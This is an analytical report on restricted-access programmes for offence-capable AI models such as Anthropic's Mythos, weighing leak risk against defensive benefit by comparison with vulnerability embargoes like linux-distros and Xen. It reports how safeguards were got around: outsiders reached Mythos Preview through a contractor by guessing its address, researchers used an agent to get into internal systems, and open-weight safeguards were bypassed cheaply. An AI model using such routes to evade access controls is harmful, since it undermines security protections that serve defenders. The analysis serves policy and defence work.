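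Fewer people can therefore leak the weights than the number of users suggests. But Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of those services presumably matters too. Neither of Anthropic's two progress reports on Glasswing mentions a theft of weights, though a careful thief would try to avoid detection.

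Distillation is a slower way to copy a model than stealing its weights. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it belongs to whoever made it. According to Axios, the June memo raised both espionage and distillation. An account with unusual privileges is more useful for distillation because its user can get answers that the public version refuses to give.

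In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly readable data store, which Anthropic blamed on human error. The draft couldn't help anyone break into a computer, but it revealed to rivals and governments that such a model existed, about two weeks before Anthropic meant to announce it. Margaritelli's post about the CUPS flaw had a similar effect.

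Announcing a model early matters less than announcing a flaw early. A reader of the CUPS post who had access to VINCE could find the report within minutes, while a rival who learns that Anthropic has a strong model still has to train its own.

### The flaws waiting for fixes

The programmes also create ordinary vulnerability embargoes. Each unfixed flaw that a restricted model finds is a secret shared by the company that ran the model, the people who maintain the software, and sometimes an outside firm that checks the result.

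By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The company's progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the number of flaws at each stage. The model had flagged 23,019 in all. These are the ones rated high or critical:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
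| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, so the numbers shrink mostly because there are too few people. A security firm or Anthropic has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to fix it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

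The backlog had grown by November, when Infosecurity Magazine described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a fixed share of about 4%. The real share is probably higher because, as Anthropic noted in May, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. Even if there were four unrecorded fixes for every recorded one, about 4,000 flaws would still be open.

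The partners have found far more flaws in their own software, reporting at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Of these and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical by October. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey. The partners' total number of fixes is not public. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can usually repair it faster than a volunteer, and needs to tell fewer people.

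For many of the open-source flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's full description. Embargoes seldom use this method. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once a fix is out, Anthropic can publish the description and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. This proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash, without telling attackers where to look.

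A hash does not prevent rediscovery. In the Chrome data that Herr and colleagues studied, 9.5% of flaws had a second finder within three months. At that rate, other people would find about 460 of the 4,866 reported flaws within three months, even if nobody leaked anything. Many of the flaws are in obscure software that few people examine, which would lower the figure. But people are also using publicly available models to search the same code, and Anthropic says these models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

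Anthropic's disclosure policy sets the usual 90-day deadline, so a flaw that a volunteer can't fix in that time is due to become public without a patch unless Anthropic makes an exception. For flaws it reported in May, the deadline passed in August. A deadline puts useful pressure on a slow company when there are one or two flaws to fix, but applying it to thousands, many of them reported to maintainers who have already asked for fewer reports, may mostly give attackers a list of targets.

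Neither progress report mentions a theft from this store of flaws. Like vendor-sec's mail, the store would be valuable to a thief, and it is much larger. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough, and began offering open-source projects free regular scans and proposed patches. The patches are more useful than the scans because fixes are in short supply.

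### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models, to which no outside participant had access. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch cannot remove them and users have to move to different algorithms. The US post-quantum standards include replacements that rest on other mathematics and are unaffected by the findings, but installing them everywhere takes years.

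The companies had told the US government and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. No planned date for publishing the details is known, and there may not be one.

#### What came out first

The public learned of the discovery in pieces over the course of a week. People were already speculating that AI might soon break encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, devised by its unreleased models. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, and the companies later said it was unrelated to the weaknesses they announced on Saturday.

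On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American "SI companies", meaning AI companies, had told the government of discoveries that affect some of today's cryptography. The NSA also urged operators of national security systems that day to move to the new standards faster. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

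Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call that day, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, so an attentive reader could guess the likely discoverers three days before they came forward. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, briefed by the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the participants included at least one foreign government.

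In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a chaotic week in which even security experts could not tell how serious the threat was. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained." The joint statement was partly an attempt to clear up the confusion.

#### What stayed secret

The companies have not named the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement places the discoveries only "in recent months", so outsiders cannot tell how long the findings had stayed secret as of 2 December, or how far apart the two discoveries were.

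Two details that are not in the joint statement have still reached the press. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard in online finance, and The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography. Someone who knew more than the public had probably talked to reporters. If that source was a participant, this would be a minor leak under the definition used here.

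Reassurances can also reveal where to look. The post-quantum standards are safe, the November papers are unrelated, and RSA-2048 reportedly still holds. These statements help ordinary users decide how worried to be, but they also narrow a capable rival's search. AMD's message about its processors did the same for Meltdown. The comparison has limits, because outsiders took only days to reconstruct Meltdown once they had the clue, while cryptographers had missed these weaknesses for decades. But two companies have now found them within a few months of each other, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

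The two discoveries are weak evidence of a leak between the labs and stronger evidence of rediscovery, because both labs had models of similar strength and were testing them on cryptography. If the labs did find the weaknesses independently, better security at either company would not have kept the other from finding them. Better security would still protect the methods, which are what an attacker needs. The companies say they are also changing their models, including internal ones, so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

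The delay gives defenders time to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the completion of their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Two of the best-informed companies in the world therefore need at least a few months of secrecy, and other organisations will take longer. The NSA's existing timetable for national security systems already had a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

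Investors reacted to the warnings before they were told what was wrong. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the days before the joint statement, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On Saturday bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the statement does not say whether that mathematics is affected.

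## How far does the embargo record carry over to AI models?

If a rival learns the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, the leak cannot be undone. But restricted-access programmes mostly protect access to a model, which the developer can withdraw because users only send it prompts and never hold the model itself. The linux-distros record is therefore a fair guide to only some of these programmes' risks.

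### Flaws, accounts and weights

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can end. A coordinator who learns that a flaw has leaked cannot cut off access in the same way. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported the next day that Anthropic had cut off every customer. The government's order had only required it to keep out foreign nationals, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Defenders also lost access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was among those cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview.

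Stolen weights are more like a leaked flaw. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A developer whose weights are stolen loses the same control over the thief's use of the model.

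| | Embargoed flaw | Account on a hosted model | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways out | Accident, a disloyal reader, an intruder | Stolen or shared login | Theft from the developer or a cloud provider |
| Who can notice | Anyone if the outsider publishes it, otherwise almost nobody | The developer, if it keeps and reads logs | The developer, mainly during the theft |
| What ends the harm | A patch that users install | Closing the account | Nothing, though the harm shrinks as free models catch up |

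These differences make leaks less likely in some ways and more likely in others. People can give away a flaw by accident while working on it, as Greg Dahlman apparently did when he posted the systemd flaw to a public list, but they can't post a hosted model by accident. On the other hand, an account with access to a model is worth stealing for as long as it works, while a flaw under a one-week embargo soon loses its value. The linux-distros record since 2023 includes no known theft, so it provides little evidence about theft, the most likely way for model access to leak. The break-in at vendor-sec is a closer precedent.

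The number of participants has little effect on the risk to the weights, which only the developer and its cloud providers hold. In October 2026, outside researchers used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's news digest *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach the weights and that it closed the route they had used the same day.

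Detection should be easier with a hosted model, because a thief has to use a stolen account on the developer's servers. Even so, the outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April had had access for 14 days when the news came out, and Bloomberg reported that they still had it. For customers who don't let it keep records, Anthropic has announced a system that monitors for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

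A leaked account can cause much wider harm than a leaked flaw, which affects one product or the few that share it. An outsider with access to an offence-capable model can look for flaws in anything. Closing the account stops the search, but the outsider keeps what the search found, and each discovery is an ordinary secret flaw that no one can recall.

### How long does a restriction last?

Restrictions on a model have no equivalent to the patch that ends an embargo. They stop being useful when people can get equal capability elsewhere, most likely from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Several groups estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

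UK AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put another Chinese model further behind in overall ability. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in overall ability since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for hacking.

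Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures. In 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a harder test, taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

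| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on building exploits | Under 5 months, from launch to launch |
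| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from timing. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it well behind the best closed models. It built no complete exploit for any of 41 Chrome bugs, while the best closed models managed 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap within about six weeks, although the July result had suggested that the restriction on Mythos Preview would stay useful for a good while. In June, Anthropic had forecast that rivals generally would need 6 to 12 months, but one needed less than three.

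The lag also depends on the skill, with open models close to the best closed ones at finding flaws but further behind at turning them into attacks. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, which was two months older. On a test of building exploits, which gives credit for partial progress, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0% (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Restricting Mythos 5 therefore still kept some capability from attackers after August, mostly in building exploits.

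Other people may never independently discover a secret flaw. Around nine in ten of the Chrome flaws that Herr and colleagues studied had no second finder within three months. With a restricted model, someone else is close to certain to build a comparable one, and the 2026 estimates put the delay at four to eight months. That delay starts again with each new restricted model.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security firms tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The linux-distros list lets a flaw stay under embargo for about as long. Z.ai then released the weights with safeguards that simple techniques bypassed 64% to 100% of the time in Fasano and colleagues' tests. Removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk.

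### A programme of 150 organisations

In the formula for embargo leaks, 1 − exp(−hNt), the probability of a leak depends only on the leak rate, h, and the number of organisation-days, Nt. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June. A year of access for 150 organisations is 54,750 organisation-days, about 30% more than the linux-distros record for 2025 and 2026.

The linux-distros lists' clean record gives an upper limit of 0.7 leaks per 10,000 organisation-days, which implies a 98% chance of at least one leak. If members had caused every early end to an embargo, the rate would be 1.4 and the chance above 99.9%. Neither rate is a best estimate. A rate of 0.17, which would have given the lists an even chance of their clean record, implies a 60% chance of at least one leak.

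Glasswing's own record provides a rough check. About 50 organisations had access for the first eight weeks and about 200 for the next eighteen, until the October tiers replaced the programme. Ignoring the suspension in June, that makes about 28,000 organisation-days and one publicly known escape, or 0.36 per 10,000 organisation-days, about half the ceiling from linux-distros. The agreement means little, because a single event is compatible with rates from about forty times lower to more than five times higher, and the escape came through a contractor that isn't among the 200.

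The analogy is loose for another reason. A flaw can leak only once, since after the first publication there is no secret left, so the chance of at least one leak is the natural thing to calculate. Accounts can leak repeatedly, and each leak ends when the developer closes the account. A more useful quantity for a model is

expected misuse = expected number of leaks × days until cut-off × harm per day

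Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of days on which outsiders have access. The table below shows this number for 150 organisations over a year, with two cut-off times. The 14-day figure comes from the April escape, which may have lasted longer.

| Leaks per 10,000 organisation-days | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one | Days of outside access, cut-off after 2 days | Days of outside access, cut-off after 14 days |
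|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7.8 | Over 99.9% | 16 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 98% | 8 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 93% | 5 | 37 |
| 0.17 | 0.9 | 60% | 2 | 13 |

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider does $100,000 of damage per day. At the ceiling rate, the expected damage is about $0.8 million a year if the developer closes each account after two days and $5.5 million if it takes 14 days. The chance of a leak is 98% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the sevenfold difference in damage.

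An average cut-off time can also mislead if it leaves out the leaked accounts the developer never catches, which can matter most. Suppose the developer catches nine in ten leaked accounts after two days and never notices the tenth. An unnoticed leak that starts on a random day lasts half a year on average, so the mean duration across all leaks rises to 20 days and the total to 78 days of outside access. That is worse than catching every leak after 14 days.

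#### Harm per day

The third factor is the hardest to estimate, and it varies. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six successive releases of Firefox, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For each release, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, the time limit was 48 hours, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. An outsider whose account is cut off after two days may therefore already have a working browser exploit.

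The harm from a leak should exclude what an attacker could do with a free model. In April, an account with Mythos Preview gave an outsider abilities that no open model had. By September the same account would have added little, because GLM-5.3 could do nearly the same. A leak's harm per day therefore falls as open models catch up, so leaks in the first months matter most.

The same formula applies to stolen weights, but the second factor, the length of access, is much longer. If someone copied the weights at launch and open models took five months to catch up, the thief would have the model for about 150 days. A 5% chance of theft therefore adds 7.5 days of expected outside access, about as much as a year of account leaks at the ceiling rate with a two-day cut-off. If the thief published the weights, anyone could use them, and the formula would need a term for the number of users.

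#### Counting readers

Counting each participant as one organisation ignores how many users it has, which can be thousands. If each linux-distros member has four readers, as assumed earlier, the ceiling rate is 0.18 leaks per reader per 10,000 days. If each of the 150 organisations gives 25 people access, as Anthropic's top tier allows, the expected number of leaks in a year rises from 3.9 to about 24. One participant that let 2,000 employees use the model would add another 13.

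Those numbers are probably too high, because a login is all that a model's user can expose. Grimes's rates for individual conspirators are much lower. His lowest rate, about 4 exposures per million people per year, would give the 3,750 users a 1.5% chance of at least one leak in a year. His highest, 245 per million, would give them a 60% chance. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1,600, and nobody has published a rate for stolen or shared AI accounts that would narrow the range.

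More users also make an outsider harder to spot, because the developer has more normal traffic to compare the outsider with and more odd but innocent behaviour to rule out. Adding users can therefore increase both the number of leaks and the number of days it takes to cut off an outsider's access.

### Is restriction futile?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought the April escape "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that every added company made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His reasoning is consistent with the leak model. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That may be right, since a state has far more resources than a group of hobbyists, but he offered no evidence,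 and nothing public confirms it.

Restricting access can still help even if leaks are inevitable. At the ceiling rate with a 14-day cut-off, outsiders have 55 days of access in a year. A hundred criminal groups using an equally capable open-weight model every day would together exceed that total on the first day. Leaked accounts undo a restriction only if outsiders keep them for months or use them to copy the model.

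The better arguments that restricting access is futile concern rival models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe argues that open weights let attackers run long hacking tasks unobserved, while defenders are denied the strongest model. He expects a black market to develop for hosting such models. In June, over 100 security experts and executives made a related point in a letter asking the US government to lift its order. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported.

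The letter was partly right. In April, UK AISI saw a jump in hacking ability in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic was not alone. But no open model could yet match either at building exploits, and an attacker with GLM-5.2 was noticeably worse off than one with Mythos. Saxe's complaint about defenders is harder to answer. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best available tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time, and everyone else had to wait for the same open models as the attackers.

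Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in the autumn and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. His main evidence was that little had visibly gone wrong in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Then, in late October, a wave of critical flaws appeared, including ones in PHP and GitLab, and some people called it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

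The quiet month doesn't settle the matter. The model may never have been as dangerous as Anthropic thought, or defenders may have used the previous five months to fix what it would have found. Lambert's inference from September to April assumes that software was equally fragile on both dates, but Glasswing was supposed to make it less fragile.

### Or does it buy enough time?

Supporters of restriction argue that it can work even if it is temporary. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start in which defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. UK AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" and considers it short. On this view, a programme succeeds if defenders fix enough vulnerabilities before the gap closes, even if several accounts leak.

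The head start between Mythos Preview's launch and the release of GLM-5.3's weights lasted about twenty weeks, which seems to have been long enough to find flaws but too short to repair most of them. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, and the backlog had grown by November. Companies that scanned their own code probably did better. Mozilla, for example, had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox by late April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

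Such repairs also did not fully protect Firefox. Ament and colleagues broke into every release they tried in September and October, five months after Mozilla's first round of fixes. Each attack began with a flaw whose fix was already public. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, but it does suggest that a well-resourced software maker can stay ahead of a model of that strength for at least a while.

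The buying-time argument seems the stronger of the two for companies that had access, but weak for volunteers and anyone without access. It also weakens if the lag keeps shrinking. Four months is enough for a large company to scan its code and ship fixes, but not for a hospital or a water utility to replace old equipment.

### What evidence would settle it

A direct test would be to run GLM-5.3 against a set of programs as they stood on 7 April and again as they stood at the end of August. If it built far fewer working exploits for the later versions, the difference would measure how much harder the programs became to exploit during the head start. If it did equally well on both, the restriction would only have delayed the attackers. Including programs whose makers had no access to Mythos Preview would show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Ament and colleagues' experiment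 covers only recent versions of two browsers, whose makers both had access.

Anthropic's published hashes allow a second test, because they can prove that its model found a flaw before attackers exploited it. If many such flaws were still unpatched when attackers exploited them, that would support the futility side, since defenders would have had time to fix them and not used it. If attackers mostly failed against products that Glasswing members had repaired but succeeded against similar products elsewhere, that would support the other side.

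The developers also hold the evidence about leaks. They know how many accounts they have closed because outsiders were using them, how long each had been open and, where they keep logs, what the outsiders did. If they closed the accounts within days, and the outsiders did little serious hacking in that time, that would support restricting access even though a leak is nearly certain. If criminals or a foreign intelligence service had used a few of the accounts for months before August, that would vindicate Lindner. So would attacks from that period that needed an ability no public model had.

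## How large should an access programme be, and how should it be run?

At the highest leak rate that the linux-distros record allows, a programme of 150 organisations is almost certain to leak within a year. An organiser who insisted on no leaks would have to admit almost nobody, so it is more useful to judge applicants one at a time. The organiser should admit another participant if

protection added > added leak risk × harm of a leak

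Each participant in an embargo adds a leak risk of roughly its leak rate multiplied by the number of days it holds the secret. At the linux-distros ceiling of 0.7 leaks per 10,000 organisation-days, one more member of a 14-day embargo adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Telling that member is worthwhile if protecting its users is worth more than a thousandth of the harm from ending the embargo early, which would be true for most distributors with many users. For a model, giving a participant access is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the expected harm from the misuse it adds, which is its expected leaks × days until cut-off × harm per day.

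Economists first studied how long to keep a flaw secret, not how many parties to tell. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner, such as CERT/CC, that sets a protected period and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the period to get the patch out sooner. A longer period does not always produce a better patch. The model has only one vendor, so the planner never has to choose whom to tell.

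*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI developer as the planner. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a new model at once therefore doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. Giving it to the defender first does help, and the developer chooses how long to wait before the public release. Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's abilities by polling a panel of language models, so the direction of their result is more trustworthy than its size. Their analysis also includes only one defender, so it doesn't show how many defenders a programme should admit.

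### Two applicants

The best evidence on what a participant adds comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 organisations that had Mythos Preview (the eleven outside launch partners, IBM and Anthropic itself) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. Before the launch, the Glasswing organisations averaged about 29 published vulnerabilities a month each. In the six months from April, they published about 36 more a month than the Chinese firms' trend would predict. The number of severe flaws rose at least as fast as the number of minor ones.

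Mosk also found that the share of these flaws exploited within a month of publication fell from 1.4% to about 0.5%. Most of that fall came from firms publishing more flaws, since Mosk found no change in the number exploited relative to other large firms. The real benefit comes from flaws that attackers would have found later, but nobody can observe which flaws those are.

The figure of 36 may also be too high. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 12 a month, though that comparison stops in May. Flaws credited to the organisations' own security teams, who had the model, made up about a third of the rise. The table uses 12 a month for a large software maker and one a month for a marginal member, such as a firm with a single, little-used product.

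| | Large software maker | Marginal member | Marginal member, fast rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra flaws fixed in a year | 144 | 12 | 12 |
| Share that attackers would have exploited | 1.4% | 0.9% | 3% |
| Harm avoided per exploited flaw | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Protection added | $2 million | $11,000 | $36,000 |
| Expected misuse added | $36,000 | $36,000 | $17,000 |
| Admit for a full year? | Yes | No | Yes |

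The 1.4% and 0.9% are the shares of newly published flaws that attackers exploited before the launch, for the Glasswing group and other non-Chinese firms respectively. The dollar amounts and the 3% are invented for illustration. The expected misuse assumes the ceiling leak rate, a 14-day cut-off and $100,000 of harm per day.

The large maker passes easily, and would still just pass if it leaked ten times as often and only a fifth of the avoided harm were real. The marginal member fails, but it could still get 30 days of access, which would add only about $2,900 of expected misuse. If a month were long enough to find half of its flaws, the protection would be worth about $5,400.

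Mosk's data don't show where real later entrants fall. Published flaws at the 26 large non-Chinese firms rose by about a third after Glasswing expanded in June, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Nobody outside the programme knows which of those firms had joined.

### When rediscovery is fast

The last column of the table assumes that an equally capable open model appears after 150 days and from then on cuts the daily harm from a stolen account by 90%. Attackers with the open model would also find more of the marginal member's flaws, which makes fixing them more valuable. Both effects favour admitting that member. The chance of outside publication likewise favours admitting a participant to an embargo, because some of the participant's possible leaks would come after an outsider had already published the flaw.

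Other developers can match a model's abilities very quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a UK AISI evaluation, published 23 days after Glasswing's launch, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview still led on building exploits. In a US government test that Mosk cites, it scored 57.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

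A short head start also helps only participants that can fix flaws quickly. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. *SoK* (2026) reports that the median fix took 148 days in the latest quarter, based on only 28 cases. Mythos Preview's head start over open models lasted about 140 days, so a vendor that took 148 would have shipped its fix after the head start ended. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system. Repair speed should therefore count for as much as size, as it does in the linux-distros rules.

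### How the Xen Project chose

Xen is free software that lets one physical computer run many customers' virtual machines, and it underlies much of the cloud industry. The project had to decide who should hear about its flaws early and whether those told early would be allowed to protect themselves before everyone else, and it debated both questions in public.

The first policy, *Security vulnerability process* (2011), set a standard embargo of two weeks and a size threshold of 300,000 virtual machines. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) describes what happened when the policy was applied to a serious flaw the following spring. The security team notified the list on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. One member wanted a longer embargo and lobbied other members for it. When the team still refused, the member put pressure on the employers of some of the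 team. On the last night it went to the discoverer's employer, and the discoverer asked for a delay. The policy let the discoverer set the date, so the team gave in with less than four hours left.

The flaw became public on 12 June, six weeks late. Two days after the original disclosure date, outsiders began writing to say they had heard something was wrong. The delay's one benefit was that the team realised in the third week that its original fix was incomplete.

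During the embargo, a cloud provider below the size threshold had asked to join. Jackson asked the community whether to admit smaller providers, and whether members could install fixes before public disclosure or only prepare them. Jan Beulich, a Xen developer, replied that installing them early gave some companies an unfair advantage. The project then held a poll on early notice, reported in Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results*.

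| Who hears early | Excellent | Happy | Unhappy | Terrible | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Software vendors only | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Vendors and a strict subset of users | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Vendors and a wide set of users | 11 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The widest option had the most support. Some opponents thought no user should be told before the rest, while others apparently wanted a smaller group. Xen's committers, the developers who control its code, then unanimously approved the change, and Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* opened the list to hosting companies, vendors and distributors of any size. The threshold of 300,000 now applies only to organisations that run Xen for their own use.

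The second question stayed open until another flaw, in the autumn of 2014, led Amazon, Rackspace and SoftLayer to restart their cloud machines. Some members installed the fix during the embargo. Others had thought the policy forbade this and felt cheated, according to the discussion that followed Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014). The project settled the matter with a new rule in February 2015 (Xen Project, 2015). Members may normally install a fix before the planned disclosure date, and each advisory states whether they may. The security team forbids it only when a visible change in behaviour could help an outsider rediscover the flaw. Members may tell customers that an issue exists and give its Xen number and the planned date, but they may not describe it.

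The two decisions depend on each other. Beulich's objection is much weaker if a small hosting company can join on the same terms as Amazon. Early installation is also safer for cloud providers than for Linux distributors, because a provider's customers can't inspect the software underneath their virtual machines, while a distributor's customers receive the patched files. An AI programme faces a similar question when a participant finds a flaw in a shared open-source component and wants to fix its own copy first. Xen's answer suggests allowing this if outsiders can't see the change.

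Fair admission makes for a longer list, which is more likely to leak. The list in the Xen Project's *Security policy* names 75 organisations, including its own security team. At the linux-distros ceiling rate, the other 74 would have a 7% chance of leaking a two-week embargo, compared with 2.3% for 24 members. Xen Project (2018) counted 14 batches of advisories in 12 months, two of them outside its control. With a list of today's size, twelve embargoes a year would carry a 58% chance of at least one leak. *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* (Kerner, 2015) reports that Lars Kurth, who chaired the project's advisory board, acknowledged the traditional advice to keep such lists as small as possible. The added risk still looks reasonable under the admission rule, because each hosting company adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance that an embargo leaks and protects all its customers.

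### Running the programme

#### Measures with a failure behind them

Developers should put contractors with access through the same checks as partners and count them towards the same limits. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April got in through a contractor's environment, and they reportedly guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*. The Xen Project took a stricter line in 2014 and refused consultants who help others run Xen, but told them their clients might qualify.

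Organisers should also avoid keeping every finding in one shared store, because intruders read the collected secrets on both Zardoz and vendor-sec. The White House announced a clearinghouse on 14 July 2026 to receive, check and route flaws found with AI, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A central office is useful for sorting duplicates and deciding who should fix what. It could delete each report once the maker has it, so that a thief would find only days' worth of reports rather than years' worth.

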